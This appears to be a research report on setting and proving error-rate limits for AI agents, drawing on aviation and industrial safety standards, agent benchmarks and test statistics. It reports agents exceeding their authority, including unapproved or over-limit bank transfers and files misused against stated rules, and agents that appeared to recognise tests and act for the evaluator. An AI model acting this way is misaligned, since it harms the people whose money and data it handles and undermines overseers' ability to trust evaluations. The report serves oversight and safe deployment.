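Expected loss is a poor guide when one error could end the business. Suppose a small company's agent makes 20,000 deletions a year and gets 1 in 200,000 wrong, and each error costs $500,000. The expected loss per deletion is $2.50, less than the $5 check, so under the rule the agent should act alone. Skipping the checks saves the company $50,000 a year on average. But the chance of at least one error within the year is 9.5%, and a company with $400,000 in the bank would not survive it.

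A deployer may also ignore other people's losses when it decides what error rate to accept. If it bears a tenth of the cost of a wrong deletion and its customers bear the rest, the error rate it will accept rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Such a calculation would give little weight to the losses of PocketOS's customers.

One fault can cause many errors at once. If an update makes an agent misread refund amounts, it could send 5,000 wrong refunds in a morning and lose $1 million, even if its error rate averages below 1% over several years. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, the computer scientist Kaffes argues that the real threat from agents is mistakes that happen "quietly, quickly, and at scale."

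Often nobody knows *p*, especially for rare actions, and an optimistic guess can misdirect effort. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives an example from engineering. A system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails 1 time in 100,000, and the backup fails 1 time in 100. Engineers who assume that the program almost never fails will work on C. But if the program also fails 1 time in 100, it and the backup both fail 1 time in 10,000, ten times as often as C, so the engineers are improving the wrong part.

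*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) presents an algorithm that controls how often an agent acts alone when help would have improved the result. The algorithm doesn't assume any particular probability distribution. It is only a partial remedy, because it doesn't limit how much harm a single error can do.

Fixed limits on what an agent can do reduce the damage it can cause, whether its error rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and whoever pays for its mistakes. A shop whose agent issues refunds can cap each refund at $500 and all refunds at $10,000 a day, which limits the damage from a single fault. It can also restrict the agent to the records of the customer it is serving and give it no means of deleting a database.

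*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires an agent to ask a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget. Any one of these conditions is enough, so an agent that is confident but wrong still has to ask before a deletion.

### How safety engineers set failure rates

Aircraft designers start from the severity of a failure and work back to the rate they can allow. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on certifying large aircraft, uses five classes:

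| Class | Typical effect on people | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

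The FAA intends these numbers to support engineering judgement, not replace it. It also tells designers to assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however improbable, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. PocketOS had no such protection against a single mistaken request.

The figure of 1 in 1 billion comes from dividing a target accident rate among possible causes, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the aim was less than one. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the target rate.

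A deployer can budget risk in the same way. Suppose a shop's agent makes 10,000 deletions a year, and the shop accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing a database to it. The shop can then allow one disastrous error in 10 million deletions. That limit is a hundred times stricter than the one from expected loss, and it tightens further if the agent makes more deletions.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, instead sets targets for the equipment that prevents an accident. IEC (2022), the body that publishes it, gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers give each such safety function a safety integrity level, or SIL, according to how much it has to reduce the risk. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the bands for functions that only act on occasional demand:

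| Level | Probability that the function fails when needed | Risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Rabanser and colleagues say SIL 4 requires a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but for these functions that figure is the lower limit of the SIL 4 band. Failures of systems that work continuously are measured per hour, and HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, does not accept claims of less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

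For an agent, the share of errors that a check misses, 1 − *d*, corresponds to a SIL. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong deletion 1 time in 1,000, and the shop will accept a wrong deletion going through at most 1 time in 100,000. The check may then miss at most 1 error in 100, which is the strict end of SIL 1. The shop can't call its check SIL 1, though, because the standard also governs how engineers specify, build and maintain a safety function.

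A second check helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the first, because the chance that both fail is then higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities. In a worked example from The 61508 Association, two shut-off valves back each other up, and 10% of failures affect both. Under the example's formula, these shared failures account for about nine-tenths of the probability that the pair fails.

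Ghanem (2026) raises the same concern in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* about using one AI model to check another, because models with similar training may miss the same errors. Ghanem measures this with ρ, the share of the first model's own errors that the checker misses divided by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. If a checker misses 10% of planted errors and ρ is 4, it misses 40% of the first model's own errors, so *d* is 60% rather than the 90% suggested by the test with planted errors. The size of ρ for customer service agents is an open question, since Ghanem's argument concerns software security and is partly a hypothesis. A fixed program that compares a refund with the price of the order doesn't share the model's blind spots, but it only catches the errors it was written to catch.

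### Does the analogy hold for agents?

The calculations behind SIL bands work best for parts that wear out. IEC separates random hardware failures from systematic failures, such as software errors and wrong specifications. The valve example covers only random hardware failures.

Software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program gives a right or wrong answer to each input, and that its failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. An AI model adds some randomness because it can respond differently to the same request, but its error rate still depends on what people ask it to do.

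Suppose an agent gets 0.1% of ordinary refunds wrong and 20% of refunds on orders paid partly with a gift card. If 1% of refunds involve gift cards, the overall error rate is 0.3%, well within the 1% limit. If that share rises to 10% after Christmas, the error rate rises to 2.1%, even though nobody has changed the agent. For this reason, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) requires the inputs in the old and new uses to be similar before a good record in the old use counts as evidence for the new one. For an agent, this means setting a limit for each narrow kind of request and measuring the error rate again when the mix of requests changes.

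It also matters whether the error rate is measured per hour or per input, because a program that handles more inputs in an hour needs a lower error rate on each one to meet the same hourly target. Butler and Finelli convert a failure probability of 1 in 1 billion over a ten-hour flight into a rate per input. For a program that reads ten inputs a second, the rate is about 3 in 10^15, and testing for it would take more than a million years. A program that receives one input a day, and that engineers can test just as quickly, would need only 1.3 years of testing. An agent's deletions are more like the daily input, so a deployer can prove more about them than an aircraft maker can about flight control software. Even so, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

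The FAA doesn't rely on testing alone either. Complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively, so it requires a more rigorous development process when a failure would be more severe. Deployers of agents can borrow the FAA's rules that worse outcomes must be less likely and that no single failure may be catastrophic. The aviation numbers are of little use to them, because those numbers cover injuries and deaths per flight hour, while a shop would measure its losses in money per call.

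### Four yardsticks for one refund agent

Suppose an agent gets 0.8% of refunds wrong, each error costs $200, and a $2 review of each refund would catch every error. Whether the agent may issue refunds without review depends on the standard applied.

Under the expected-loss yardstick, the agent may issue refunds without the check, because the average loss of $1.60 per refund is less than the check costs. This is the only one of the four yardsticks that gives a dollar spent on checks the same weight as a dollar lost to errors.

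If the standard is parity with a competent human, the agent fails when the shop's experienced workers get 0.5% of refunds wrong and passes when they get 1% wrong. The comparison is intuitive, but few shops are likely to know their workers' error rate. Even the FAA considers it infeasible to put numbers on the probability of crew errors. An agent can also cause larger losses than a worker with the same error rate, because it could send 5,000 wrong refunds in a morning and a worker wouldn't.

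Setting a fixed maximum error rate for each level of severity ignores the cost of checking the agent's actions. If the shop allows at most 0.1% errors for payments above $100, the agent doesn't meet the limit. An auditor can easily apply such a limit, but the cutoff is arbitrary, since a $101 payment is hardly more dangerous than a $99 one.

The last yardstick comes from British safety law, which requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its test from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

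There is no official formula for "grossly", but HSE records rules of thumb that let costs reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public. With a factor *F*, the agent may act unchecked only if *F* × *p* × *L* × *d* is below *c*. Even a factor of 2 raises the $1.60 to $3.20, so a worker has to check the refunds. The limit on the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, or to 0.1% with a factor of 10.

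ALARP was designed for risks of injury, so applying it to refunds is only an analogy, but it corrects some faults of expected loss. HSE counts risks to the public as well as to employees, and doesn't consider whether a company can afford a precaution. It also gives more weight to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, which suggests giving extra weight to agent errors that happen all at once.

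The yardsticks can be combined. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, describes three regions of risk: unacceptable, tolerable only if as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and broadly acceptable. This seems the best model for agents. A fixed ceiling rules out actions that could ruin somebody, a weighted comparison of costs governs the middle region, and trivial actions need no limit of their own. Parity with staff is a useful extra condition for routine work, where the loss per error is so small that the other yardsticks would allow sloppy service.

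### Two objections

One objection is that an error rate means little for open-ended work. If a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a project, there is no list of correct actions, and two good programmers might disagree about many of the agent's changes.

This is a good argument against a single rate for the whole agent, but a deployer can still set limits for particular actions within open-ended work, such as deleting a storage volume or publishing a new version. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise agents, developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. A person must approve actions marked "always", while those marked "never" run automatically. Clicking a button is marked "maybe" because the effect depends on the button, so a second AI model decides whether to ask for approval.

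The objection is stronger for tools that can do almost anything, such as a command line, which can list files or erase them. No single error rate makes sense for such tools, and it is safer to let the agent work on a copy so that its mistakes don't damage the original. Somebody also has to define what counts as an error. IEC cites a study of 34 control system incidents in which a faulty specification was the primary cause of 44%. A vague instruction to an agent can cause similar trouble, and measuring the agent's error rate more precisely won't help.

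The other objection is that a strict standard keeps useful agents out of service. If staff get 2% of refunds wrong and an agent gets 1% wrong, an error ceiling of 0.1% would leave refunds to the staff, who make more mistakes. The ceiling should therefore apply only to refunds the agent issues without a human check. An agent that exceeds it can still prepare refunds for a worker to approve.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that users who get too many approval requests start to click "approve" by reflex, which lowers *d*. It recommends that software block dangerous actions, approve low-risk ones automatically and send only the rest to a person. This should leave few interruptions in customer service, where most steps change nothing.

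Well-placed checks can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.54% less time when the agent asked for confirmation at chosen points than when users checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the confirmations. The paper's model minimises time and counts an error as work to redo, so it can't set a standard for actions that nobody can redo.

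Reducing the loss from a mistake is often the cheapest way to relax a strict limit on the error rate. If a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion cuts the cost of a mistake from $500,000 to $500, the highest error rate at which it makes financial sense to skip a $5 check rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. A delay is unsuitable where waiting is itself dangerous, for example when an agent has to block a fraudulent payment within seconds. Ghanem's five criteria for how far to automate an action are time pressure, the action's consequences, whether people can reverse it, whether they can verify it, and its exposure to attackers.

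### Requirements for one customer service agent

The table below applies these ideas to the shop's support agent, with invented amounts. A worker's check costs $2 and an engineer's $5, and both catch every error. The maximum error rate is the largest share of calls that may take effect wrongly after any check. It starts as the cost of a check divided by the largest possible loss. That figure is halved where the customer bears the loss, and divided by ten for a deletion that could ruin the shop and harm its customers, following HSE's rules of thumb. The shop's staff get 1% of routine actions wrong, so the agent may never exceed 1%, even where the calculation would allow more.

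| Action | Severity: largest loss and who bears it | Reversibility | Maximum error rate per call | Required check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up an order | None directly | Nothing to undo | No separate limit | Software confirms that the order belongs to the customer |
| Change a delivery address | Low: $40, customer | Reversible until the parcel leaves | 1% | The customer receives the new address and can correct it |
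| Refund up to $50 | Low: $50, shop | Only if the recipient pays it back | 1% | Software enforces the order price and a daily total of $2,000 |
| Refund $50 to $500 | Medium: $500, shop | Only if the recipient pays it back | 0.4% | A worker approves each refund until tests show that the agent meets the limit |
| Charge a saved card | Medium: $500, customer | By refund, if somebody notices | 0.2% | The customer confirms the amount, and software blocks duplicates |
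| Delete one customer's records | High: $1,000, customer | Restorable for 30 days | 0.25% | An engineer approves, and permanent deletion waits 30 days |
| Delete the customer database | Ruinous: $500,000, shop and customers | Only from a separate copy | 1 in 1 million | The agent has no access, and two engineers must act together |

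## How reliable are agents now, and how can a required error rate be shown?

In recent public tests, the best agents range from making no payment errors in 80 tasks to failing about half of their banking tasks. None of these tests is large enough to show an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per task, let alone the 1 in 1 million that the shop allows for deleting its customer database.

### The Princeton study

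The most detailed measurements come from a study by Rabanser and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They built agents on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and ran them on two tests. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, where another model plays the customers.

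Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword the instructions the way hurried people type, with typos and abbreviations. They made tool calls fail at random with timeouts and server errors. They also changed data formats, so that a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched the record for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

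From these runs they calculated twelve measures:

| Dimension | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of steps, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its normal accuracy the agent keeps with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a Brier score that combines the two |
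| Safety | How often the agent breaks no rule (compliance), and how bad the violations are when it does (harm severity) |

Outcome consistency is calculated from *p*, the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. Each task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, 0.64 if the agent solves it nine times in ten, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The formula is one minus the ratio of the variance in pass-or-fail results to its maximum, which occurs at *p* = 0.5.

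An earlier preprint used an incorrect formula for this measure. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results site, the old formula gave zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree. A task solved four times in five therefore scored zero, the same as one solved half the time, but scores 0.36 under the corrected formula. Rabanser and colleagues reported scores of 30% to 75% in their blog post on the preprint. The corrected scores, averaged over both tests, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

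Each robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks as written and 72% when they are reworded scores 0.9.

For the Brier score, the researchers square the gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), average the squares and subtract the result from 1. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Calibration alone can mislead. If an agent reports 90% confidence on every refund and gets 90% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop find the 10% it got wrong.

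The safety score is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, on the scale already described, where a medium violation counts 0.5. For example, Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* records violations in 6.4% of runs with an average severity of 0.6, so the score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. The score is this high even though GPT-4o must have rated at least one violation as high severity, since the average is above the weight of a medium violation.

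Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score by averaging consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave out safety because an average could hide rare disasters, and treat any fall in safety as a separate limit. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in their data, broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs and scored 0.70 overall. Including its safety score of 0.55 in the average would have lowered the overall score only to 0.66.

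### What changed in 24 months

Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. The τ-bench figures below come from the GPT-5.5 results and two companion pages from Princeton University, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

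| Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Runs with a violation | Overall reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 64.1% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 5.1% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 6.4% | 0.89 |

Overall reliability rose slowly partly because of how the score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of the score and had almost no room to grow, since even Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.98 on robustness. An agent that fails four-fifths of its tasks has little accuracy to lose when conditions get worse. Most of the rise in overall reliability from 0.70 to 0.89 comes from predictability.

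The finding on consistency is harder to explain away. GPT-5.5 solves nearly four times as many tasks as Claude 3 Haiku but is only slightly more consistent. Claude 3 Haiku reached 0.76 because failing the same task every time also counts as consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways.

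Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models. Results were weaker for discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Discrimination is more useful to a shop that wants to send doubtful refunds to a worker. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 was more confident about a randomly chosen success than a randomly chosen failure 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For most of the 15 models, setting aside low-confidence τ-bench tasks improved accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random.

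Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation for every model was wrong charges and refunds, which are among the worst errors for a shop.

Most agents also handled tool failures well, but the test was mild. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls. In their pseudocode, the software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. Only about a tenth of the faults remain after three retries, so roughly 2% of the agent's calls would fail. Nine in ten of the faults also produce an explicit error, such as a timeout.

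Agents do much worse when a tool returns a wrong answer that looks normal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested seven open models on counting tasks with such faults, and the models reported a wrong count in 74% of the affected runs.

### How far to trust these scores

The τ-bench results come from 26 airline tasks. The test originally had 50, but Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys, and Rabanser and colleagues dropped those. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) also found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks, because some tasks require the agent to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged.

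With so few tasks, one or two results can look like a trend. The published τ-bench figures for the three models in the table fit three runs per task, or 78 in all, not the five that the paper describes. If there were three runs per task, GPT-5.2 gave mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, while GPT-5.2 broke a rule in four runs and GPT-5.5 in five. Both differences are too small to show whether agents have improved, but both models did break rules far less often than Claude 3 Haiku, which had 50 violations.

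GPT-4o identified the violations, and it is much weaker than the newest models it assessed. Nobody knows how many wrong refunds it missed or flagged by mistake, and Rabanser and colleagues list human-checked safety scores as future work. They also ran each model in a single agent design per test and set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in real use.

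Agents could find the answers to GAIA in a file in their working directory or on websites that hosted copies of the test. The team blocked this access before publishing the final results.

In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say they might be wrong about the future, since a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt the trend will stay linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That seems the safer assumption for a deployer, who in any case needs to know how reliable its current agent is.

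A good result on one safety test also does little to predict the result on another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the 40 agent safety tests in their survey and compared the rankings. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement among the four tests was 0.10, which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is natural because the tests cover different risks, but a shop choosing an agent to handle refunds should still use a test of refunds.

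### Success once and success every time

A programmer who asks an agent for the same piece of code eight times and keeps a version that passes the tests needs only one success. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@*k*. But a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds needs it to get the refund right for every customer who makes the same request. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^*k* to measure this kind of reliability. It is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed.

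If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.8 and eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%, but the chance that all eight succeed is 17%.

Researchers estimate pass^*k* from more than *k* runs by calculating the share of *k*-run groups in which every run succeeded. If an agent solves a task in six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 54%. Researchers then average these estimates over tasks.

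*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gives both kinds of figure for four recent models. Each model made eight attempts at 25 banking tasks in which it received all its instructions at the start.

| Model | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in eight | Tasks solved all eight times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 68% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 76% | 0% |
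| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 80% | 4% |

Opus and Gemini had similar success rates on single attempts, but Opus solved six tasks every time, while Gemini solved none that consistently. A bank might consider giving Opus those six tasks. Grok solved the same number of tasks at least once as GPT-6.1 Sol, but it solved only one reliably.

Retrying helps only if somebody can tell which attempts failed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a cheap model passed 29.6% of τ-bench airline tasks on a single attempt, but only 8.0% on all five attempts. The runs that broke the airline's policy produced no error message, so the airline would not have known to retry them.

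### Recent tests with money and files

The newest models in the Princeton results were released in May 2026. Other researchers have since tested newer models on payments and on tasks where an agent can do damage.

One of Rupawalla's tasks asks the agent to credit a merchant for two returns and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, agents subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged them again, which usually left the merchant $344.20 short. Either step would have been fine alone, but the agents didn't check the combined effect.

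Agents also made payments without permission. In nine of the tasks with a simulated bank employee, the agent had to get approval for a specific payment before making it. In 41 (16%) of the 255 attempts in which the agent paid, it had no approval or paid a different amount from the one approved. Gemini 4 Argon once transferred $51,800 when the bank had authorised only $43,650. Grok 4.7, which had the lowest success rate in the table above, had no such violation in 67 attempts, so task success and compliance with limits need separate tests. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet run financial workflows unsupervised. Arcanum Labs, the company that supplied the tasks, keeps them private so that models can't train on them, and outsiders can't check the grading.

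Results on small purchases look better. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models digital wallets and 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Across all the models, 119 of the 960 runs failed with at least one such error.

Models differed widely, even within one family. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine of the requests it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Some sellers were designed to be dishonest, so these aren't error rates for ordinary shopping, though an honest supplier can also bill twice by accident. BlockRun, which ran the test, also operates the service that connected the agents to the models. The test ran each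 model once per task, with purchases worth a few cents.

For coding agents, the main concern is unintended damage done while completing a task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses software to check whether an agent completed a harmless task and whether it caused such damage. Recent agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing harm. A score based only on completion would not have reflected nearly all of the damage. The cases were selected to expose this problem, so agents presumably do better on most ordinary coding tasks.

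### How many clean trials are enough?

Three models made no payment errors in 80 tasks, but their true error rates may not be zero. If an agent errs with probability *p* per trial, independently each time, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

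| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate per trial |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first row applies to the banking tasks that an agent solved eight times out of eight. The third row applies to an agent that never broke a rule in five runs of 26 τ-bench tasks, and shows what such a result could establish. Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Demonstrating that accuracy takes between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure.

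A short test often passes an agent that should fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that if the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, a set of 313 test prompts will find no harm 73% of the time.

A strict test can also fail an agent that is good enough. If the limit is 1 error in 10,000 demands, an agent with half that error rate, 1 in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. The tester can continue after one error, but the error raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the test then needs about 47,000 trials in all, with no further errors. The tester should fix such a rule in advance, because testing until the results look good makes it more likely that an unreliable agent will pass by chance.

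The shop could feasibly show that its agent meets some of the error limits. It would need about 750 refunds without an error for the 0.4% limit on refunds between $50 and $500, and 1,500 charges without an error for the 0.2% limit on charging a saved card. But the limit of 1 in 1 million for deleting the customer database would require 3 million trials without an error.

For the middle of this range, writing 30,000 realistic tasks that differ from one another and have known right answers is much harder than paying for the computing power to run them. Claude Fable 5.2 cost Chen and colleagues about $2.21 per question in a separate research test. At that price, 30,000 trials would cost about $66,000, which a large company could afford.

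### When the bound does not hold

The rule of three requires independent trials, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. If an agent always handles a given task the same way, five runs of each of 26 tasks provide no more information than one run of each, and the bound is 11% instead of 2.3%. For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of one task. With *k* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 130 runs count as about 43 independent runs, and the bound is 7%. Repeating tasks therefore provides less information about tasks outside the test when the agent is more consistent.

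The bound assumes that the checker, whether a person or another model, catches every error. If the checker catches only a share *d* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*nd*). For example, if the checker misses half the errors and finds none in 3,000 trials, the bound is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that after an update or a change of model, developers must estimate failure rates again from fresh runs. The new version may well be better. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, and version 5.2 passed 25. But nobody could have predicted the second result from the first, and the next version might do worse. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a small change to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour, and they recommend rerunning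 reliability tests automatically with each change.

Unfamiliar inputs are the most serious difficulty, because more trials of the same kind don't test them. The bound applies only to requests drawn from the same mix as the test. Suppose the shop's agent completes 30,000 test refunds without an error, and 1% of them involve gift cards. The bound is 1 in 10,000 for the whole mix, but only 1 in 100 for the 300 gift card refunds. If 1 in 1,000 actual requests is of a kind that the test left out, the agent might get every one of those wrong, and its true error rate could be eleven times the 1 in 10,000 bound.

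Rabanser and colleagues explain that classical reliability engineering assumes a known mix of demands, which agents don't have because they can meet any web page, tool or instruction. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a similar point about statistical certificates for agents, which hold only under assumptions that the audits don't test. This is less of a problem for a narrow agent. The shop can list most kinds of refund request from its own records, but nobody can list what users will ask of an agent that controls a whole computer.

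An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In one of Rupawalla's development runs, an agent described an email as "likely planted". In another, Gemini split a $204 credit into two deposits because it reasoned that "the evaluator" had to see two. Neither action did any harm, but a test record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability if the agent was trying to satisfy a grader who will be absent in real use.

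### Evidence from live use

A staged release lets a deployer collect real requests without taking the full risk, and testing on those requests partly solves the problem of choosing a realistic mix. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must meet before it moves from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to production.

In the next stage, the shop's agent can prepare real refunds for a worker to approve, and each refund the worker checks counts as a trial. With 50 refunds a day between $50 and $500, the shop would reach the required 750 trials in 15 days. If the worker catches only half of the errors, the shop needs 1,500 refunds with no errors found, which would take 30 days. The shop can estimate the share of errors the worker catches by adding some deliberately wrong refunds to the queue and counting how many the worker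 stops.

A shop that tests the agent and the check separately can support a much stricter limit. Showing directly that a wrong refund gets through at most 1 time in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials. Suppose instead that 3,000 clean trials show that the agent proposes a wrong refund at most 1 time in 1,000. The check then stops all of 300 planted errors, which shows that it misses at most 1 in 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 100,000 after only 3,300 trials. The confidence is a little lower, at least 90%, because either bound could be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the check catches the agent's own errors as well as it catches planted ones. That is doubtful if the agent and the check use the same model, given Ghanem's argument about shared blind spots.

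Releasing an update to a few customers first limits the damage if the update is faulty. Suppose a larger shop issues 1,000 refunds a day and an update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 2%. If the new version handles 5% of refunds and a worker checks each of those, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error within three days, and should expect about three errors in that time. If the new version had handled every refund, it would have made about 60 errors over the same three days.

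After full release, the shop can keep checking a random sample of refunds. It can't rely on complaints, because customers complain about refunds that are too small but rarely about ones that are too large. The sample should also be large enough for the shop to detect a change in time. At an error rate of 2%, the shop must check about 150 refunds for a 95% chance that the sample contains an error. If it checks one refund in ten, it will have issued 1,500 by then, about 30 of them wrong. Rabanser and colleagues propose also watching for indirect signs, such as a sudden change in how often the agent calls its tools, which might give an earlier warning.

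Live evidence is of little use for an action that could ruin the shop, because the first recorded error may be the one that ruins it. Evidence also accumulates too slowly, since 3 million error-free trials would take 300 years at 10,000 deletions a year.

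## How can the requirement be enforced before and after an action runs?

If testing can't show that an agent is reliable enough to delete the customer database, the shop can deny the agent access or make sure staff can easily reverse a mistaken deletion. Most of these controls are older than AI agents, and many work even when the model is wrong.

### Why an instruction is not enforcement

A model receives its instructions as text, together with the rest of the conversation. Training makes it likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the model had failed to follow an instruction. Some models acknowledged a rule and then broke it. In 28 reports, the rule had dropped out of the conversation, because the agent's software shortens long sessions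 and can lose instructions when it does. A better model wouldn't help in those cases, because it wouldn't receive the rule either.

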